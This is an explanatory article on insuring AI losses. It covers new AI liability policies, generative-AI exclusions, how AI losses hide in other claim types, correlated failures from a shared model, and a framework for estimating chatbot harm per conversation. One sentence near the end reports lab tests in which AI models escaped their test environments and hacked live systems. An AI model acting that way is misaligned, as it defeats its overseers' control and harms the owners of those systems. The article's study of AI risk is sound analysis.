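In April 2025, Armilla, a firm that issues policies for underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched what it calls the first liability insurance written specifically for AI. It now offers up to $25 million of cover per company. The policy pays for losses from wrong outputs, poor performance or an agent's actions when there has been no cyber event, according to Chaucer, one of the Lloyd's insurers behind it. Chaucer's own policy covers hacking, outages and failures of technology services, and the two firms have agreed how to divide losses that involve both policies.

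Those rules affect claims data as well as payments. If an agent deletes a customer's files by mistake, the loss belongs under the AI policy. If a hacker tricks the agent into deleting them, the loss probably belongs under the cyber policy, and a count of AI claims would not include it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and audits against that standard. An audit can find a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But the company would need to publish claims and usage data for agents with and without the certificate to show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

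### Exclusions

Other insurers are removing AI from their policies. Verisk, which owns the business that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three generative-AI exclusions available in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic cover that businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

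- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the cover for a company's products and completed work.

By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). By the middle of the year, state records contained 2,369 generative-AI exclusions in 49 states, or about 48 per state. This figure counts filings rather than policies, so one entry might apply to thousands of customers or to none. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

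No insurer licensed in the ordinary state system offered a product to replace the lost cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most other policies don't mention AI, so insurers and customers may dispute which policy, if any, should pay.

Exclusions can make AI look safer when it is becoming more harmful. Suppose AI causes 100 losses a year and insurers pay for all of them. Losses then double to 200, but insurers exclude AI from 70% of their policies. They now pay for only 60 losses, 40% fewer than before. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how many policies contain an exclusion and how many claims insurers refused because of it.

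### AI losses under other names

Businesses ranked AI second in the insurer Allianz's 2026 survey of their biggest risks, but AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in current commercial claims data. One reason is that insurers may record losses involving AI as cyber, product liability or crime claims, according to *Allianz* (2026), LiveNews.co.nz's reprint of the company's press release. Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026) reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI's role. Employees also use AI tools without telling anyone, which makes it harder to trace mistakes to the software.

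Allianz calls the confirmed losses the "tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but its evidence doesn't show how large the unconfirmed losses are. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a "grey area" in which AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove, which also makes those losses difficult or impossible to total.

Allianz proposes sorting AI losses into four types. Only one of them mainly measures mistakes by the AI itself:

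| Type of loss | Example from Hinton | What a count would mainly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A crash victim says a truck's driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot | Mistakes by the AI |
| AI-related | Investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do | Companies' statements about AI and their oversight of it |
| AI-accelerated | A fake video call costs the engineering firm Arup £20 million | Criminals' use of AI |
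| AI-dependency | An outage disables a retailer's AI stock system, and staff fall back on paper | How well companies cope without AI |

The easiest figures to find often measure something other than the AI's mistakes. Investors filed seven AI-related class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. Many of these suits accuse executives of misleading shareholders, so the number of filings could keep rising even if the software made no mistakes.

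Lawsuits in general have a similar problem. Americans filed more than 700 suits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026). Patent and copyright suits made up 23% of them, and those usually concern how a company built its AI or who owns the technology. A separate study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits contained very few cases against companies that merely use AI, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). Those companies most need insurers to price the risk of using a chatbot or agent.

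### Users, conversations, tasks or hours?

Driving has an obvious unit of exposure, the mile, but software doesn't. A company could count users, conversations, tasks or hours, and the choice can determine whether its software appears to have become safer or riskier. Suppose an AI agent completes a million half-hour tasks in one year and causes 20 losses. The next year, after an update, customers give it half as many tasks, but each takes two hours, and it causes 15 losses. Losses per million tasks rise from 20 to 30, while losses per million hours fall from 40 to 15.

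| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses per million tasks | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Losses per million hours | 40 | 15 | −63% |

Both rates are correct, but the rate per task doesn't adjust for task length, and longer tasks give the agent more chances to make a mistake. The rate per hour depends on computing speed, because an agent on faster chips might do the same work, with the same mistakes, in half the time. An insurer could avoid some of these problems by comparing only tasks of one kind, such as processing a refund.

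A raw count of AI incidents can look very different when divided by even a rough measure of use. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counted 307 AI incidents in 2024 and 453 in 2025, an increase of 48%. Over the same two years, the number of people using ChatGPT each week rose from 140 million to about 850 million. If that number grew steadily within each year, its average for 2025 was about 2.6 times its average for 2024, and incidents per ChatGPT user fell by more than 40%. This ratio isn't a real measure of risk, because the incidents involve many other kinds of AI, but the 48% increase by itself is also weak evidence about risk.

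### Suits over harm from chatbots

When a robotaxi dents a car, the owner can claim from an insurer, but most people who use chatbots have no insurance for the harm that bad advice might cause them. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning, and the delay damages their heart. Their health insurer may pay for the extra treatment, but its records will show the heart attack and not the conversation. The case enters a liability record only if the patient blames the chatbot and seeks compensation from the company behind it.

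It is much harder to prove that a chatbot caused harm than that a car crash did. Several bereaved families have sued chatbot companies after suicides, alleging that the software lacked adequate safeguards. Illness or distress may have led the person to seek the chatbot's help, so a court would have to decide whether they would have died without its replies. The evidence may run to thousands of messages.

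Several American states also sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Such suits can force a company to disclose evidence, but counting them doesn't produce a useful claim rate, because one suit may concern a single death or the treatment of millions of users. A court may also take years to decide a suit, and the company will have replaced the model by then.

Settlements come sooner but leave open whether the chatbot caused the harm. In January 2026, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google agreed to settle suits over suicides and mental harm among teenagers. By October, Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and 40 state attorneys general were asking the judge to protect its young users' data (Knauth, 2026, *States Seek Children's Data Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). People with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what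 it owes them, so the amounts paid can understate the harm.

### What would people have done instead?

Even a perfect count of chatbot claims would need a human benchmark. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical or legal question might otherwise have asked a doctor, a lawyer, a friend or nobody. Doctors and lawyers carry insurance, but friends don't, and nobody records how often friends' advice goes wrong.

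Office work also produces few claims. If an employee enters the wrong figure in a spreadsheet, a colleague may correct it or the employer may absorb the loss. A claim arises mainly when the mistake reaches a client, and the firm's insurance usually covers its work as a whole rather than each task. Courts have penalized some law firms for filing documents with citations that an AI made up, according to Hinton. To compare AI with people, an analyst would also need to know how often lawyers cite cases wrongly without AI, and how many documents they file with and without it.

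### One flaw, many customers

Claims against human drivers are mostly independent, because one driver's glance at a phone doesn't distract drivers in other cities. But customers of the same AI model are all exposed to its flaws. Michael Bruch of Allianz told Hinton that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue".

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 loss from its AI. The average is ten losses a year, or $5 million, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, most years will have between five and 15 losses. But if they all come from one shared flaw, 99 years in 100 will have no losses, and the other will have 1,000, at a cost of $500 million.

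An insurer that charged each company $10,000 would collect $10 million a year. After 20 quiet years the insurance would look very profitable, but the $200 million collected still wouldn't cover the bad year. There is an 82% chance of 20 quiet years in a row, so such a run would be almost no evidence that the insurer had charged enough.

Adding customers doesn't help, because all 1,000 have their bad year together. For a shared flaw, each year is only one observation. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths gives the number of quiet years needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a bad year is no higher than 1%:

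n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298 years

By then the models would have changed many times. Motor insurers face a milder version of this problem with rare severe crashes, but each additional million miles driven adds some information about how often they happen.

Real AI losses lie somewhere between these extremes, since customers use different models and some check the output before acting on it. Still, insurers usually reduce risk by covering many customers who are unlikely to have losses at the same time, and shared models make this less effective. One failure could also lead to claims under several types of policy at once, as Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* points out.

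### The precedent of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance also began with little data, but insurers now have enough claims to publish trends. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) reports that in the first half of 2025, the average severity of Allianz's cyber claims fell by half and the frequency of large claims fell by 30%. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, accounted for 60% of the value of large claims. Allianz attributes the improvement to better detection and response at larger companies.

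Those trends don't show how likely one failure is to hit thousands of companies at once. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, and years of ransomware claims would not have helped an insurer predict it. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could spread in the same way. It might also be harder to notice than a crash, because the model could keep running while giving slightly worse advice.

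Cyber insurers can limit such losses with caps and exclusions, and can model hypothetical disasters to estimate how much money they need. AI insurers can do the same, but their estimates depend on which disasters they think of.

### Could insurers regulate AI?

In theory, insurers could act as private regulators because they pay part of the cost when the systems they cover cause harm. A company that may have to pay for harm buys insurance, and its insurer then has a reason to inspect the software, charge more for dangerous systems and refuse to cover the worst. Customers can add pressure by buying only from insured companies, and Armilla advertises its policies to sellers who have "a deal waiting on proof of AI coverage". Insurers can also revise their demands each year as claims arrive, probably faster than a legislature could change the law.

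Munich Re already inspects models before covering them, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents. But IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes a practitioner who says that insurers across the industry do not yet treat a company's controls on AI as a standard factor in deciding whether to insure it.

The argument is weakest for the largest harms, because an insurer loses no more than the limit of its policy. Suppose a $1 million safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But an insurer with a $25 million limit would save only $125,000 a year on average. If the company has $100 million of its own to lose, it would save another $500,000. Together they would save $625,000, less than the measure costs, so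 neither has a financial reason to insist on it, and everyone else would bear most of the remaining risk.

Larger companies have more to lose. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). That is 60 times Armilla's limit. But a catastrophe could cost more than even the largest developer could pay.

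Governments can require more insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power. Plant operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund for larger accidents. The law caps their total liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap. A similar scheme for AI would give operators a reason to watch one another's safety, but someone would have to decide how large the fund should be, and there are no past claims to base that on for a kind of accident that has never happened.

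Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk they don't understand, as the new exclusions show. Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them underwriters might "just walk away" from a customer altogether. Yet an insurer that excludes AI has no financial reason to inspect it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warns that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

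Some harms have no claimant. If chatbots make millions of people slightly worse informed about an election, nobody can show a personal loss to sue for. Hinton also mentions laboratory tests in which AI models escaped their test environments and hacked into live systems. If the owners of those systems repaired them without filing a claim, a serious loss of control over an AI would not appear in insurers' records. Insurance can therefore encourage companies to prevent ordinary losses that can be compensated, but preventing catastrophes and harms spread thinly across many people also requires public rules.

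### Estimating harm per conversation

Researchers can sometimes estimate harm without waiting for claims. In their 2026 framework, Mengesha and colleagues first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They call the trend "mitigating" if use is growing and harm per use is falling, and "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use isn't falling. Other categories cover shrinking use, with harm per use either rising or falling.

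Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded as intended. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots:

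| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| People harmed in cases found in the OECD's database of news reports | 1 | 4 |

The estimated harm per conversation fell by almost half, although the danger would seem to have quadrupled if judged by news reports alone. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability that the trend was mitigating and a 10% probability that it was escalating. In the remaining cases, their method could not classify the trend.

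The researchers assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI released safer models. On those assumptions, harmful responses fell from roughly 800,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to 350,000 in the last quarter of 2025, even though the yearly total rose.

The absolute numbers are probably too high. OpenAI measured its models on "challenging" conversations about self-harm, but the researchers applied the results to all conversations about self-harm. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, which may be wrong for the character-based chatbots popular with teenagers. Harmful responses also don't always lead to injury, since many users will have ignored them.

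Some problems remain even with better data. In the framework's driverless-car example, which uses federal crash reports, incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which may explain some of the fall. The method also works poorly for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't reveal how often they try. The researchers could not classify the trends for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams.

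### Incident reports

Compulsory reports would reduce the need for such estimates, but current laws require few reports. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but it doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

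Public databases therefore rely mostly on the news. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries between May and July 2026, some of them for earlier events. Before an incident appears in a database, someone must notice the harm, recognize AI's role, record it and report it. The database's editors must then find the report and judge it relevant. If half of the remaining incidents pass each of these six steps, fewer than 2% reach the database. If publicity then raises the share that pass to three-quarters at two steps, the count more than doubles without any change in harm.

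### Pooling claims

Insurers could make their records much more useful by agreeing on common codes. According to Hinton, Allianz is developing a way to record AI's role in causing losses across all its types of insurance. The Highway Loss Data Institute's studies of driver assistance show what researchers can learn from pooled records.

For each claim, insurers would need to record the AI product and version, what it was doing, and whether a person approved the action. They should include claims they refused because of an exclusion. They would also need the number of tasks that all insured customers gave the software, including customers who never claimed. Software companies often have this information already, because they keep logs and charge for use.

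Tax returns would be a good place to start. Accountants commonly carry insurance for professional mistakes, each return is a natural unit of exposure, and the same firm can prepare some returns with AI and some without. Suppose human accountants have five claims per 10,000 returns. If an AI system prepared 7,400 similar returns without a claim, its claim rate would be significantly lower, as long as the insurer had waited for tax authorities to find any mistakes. The firm would have to assign returns at random, or its accountants might give the AI only the easy ones.
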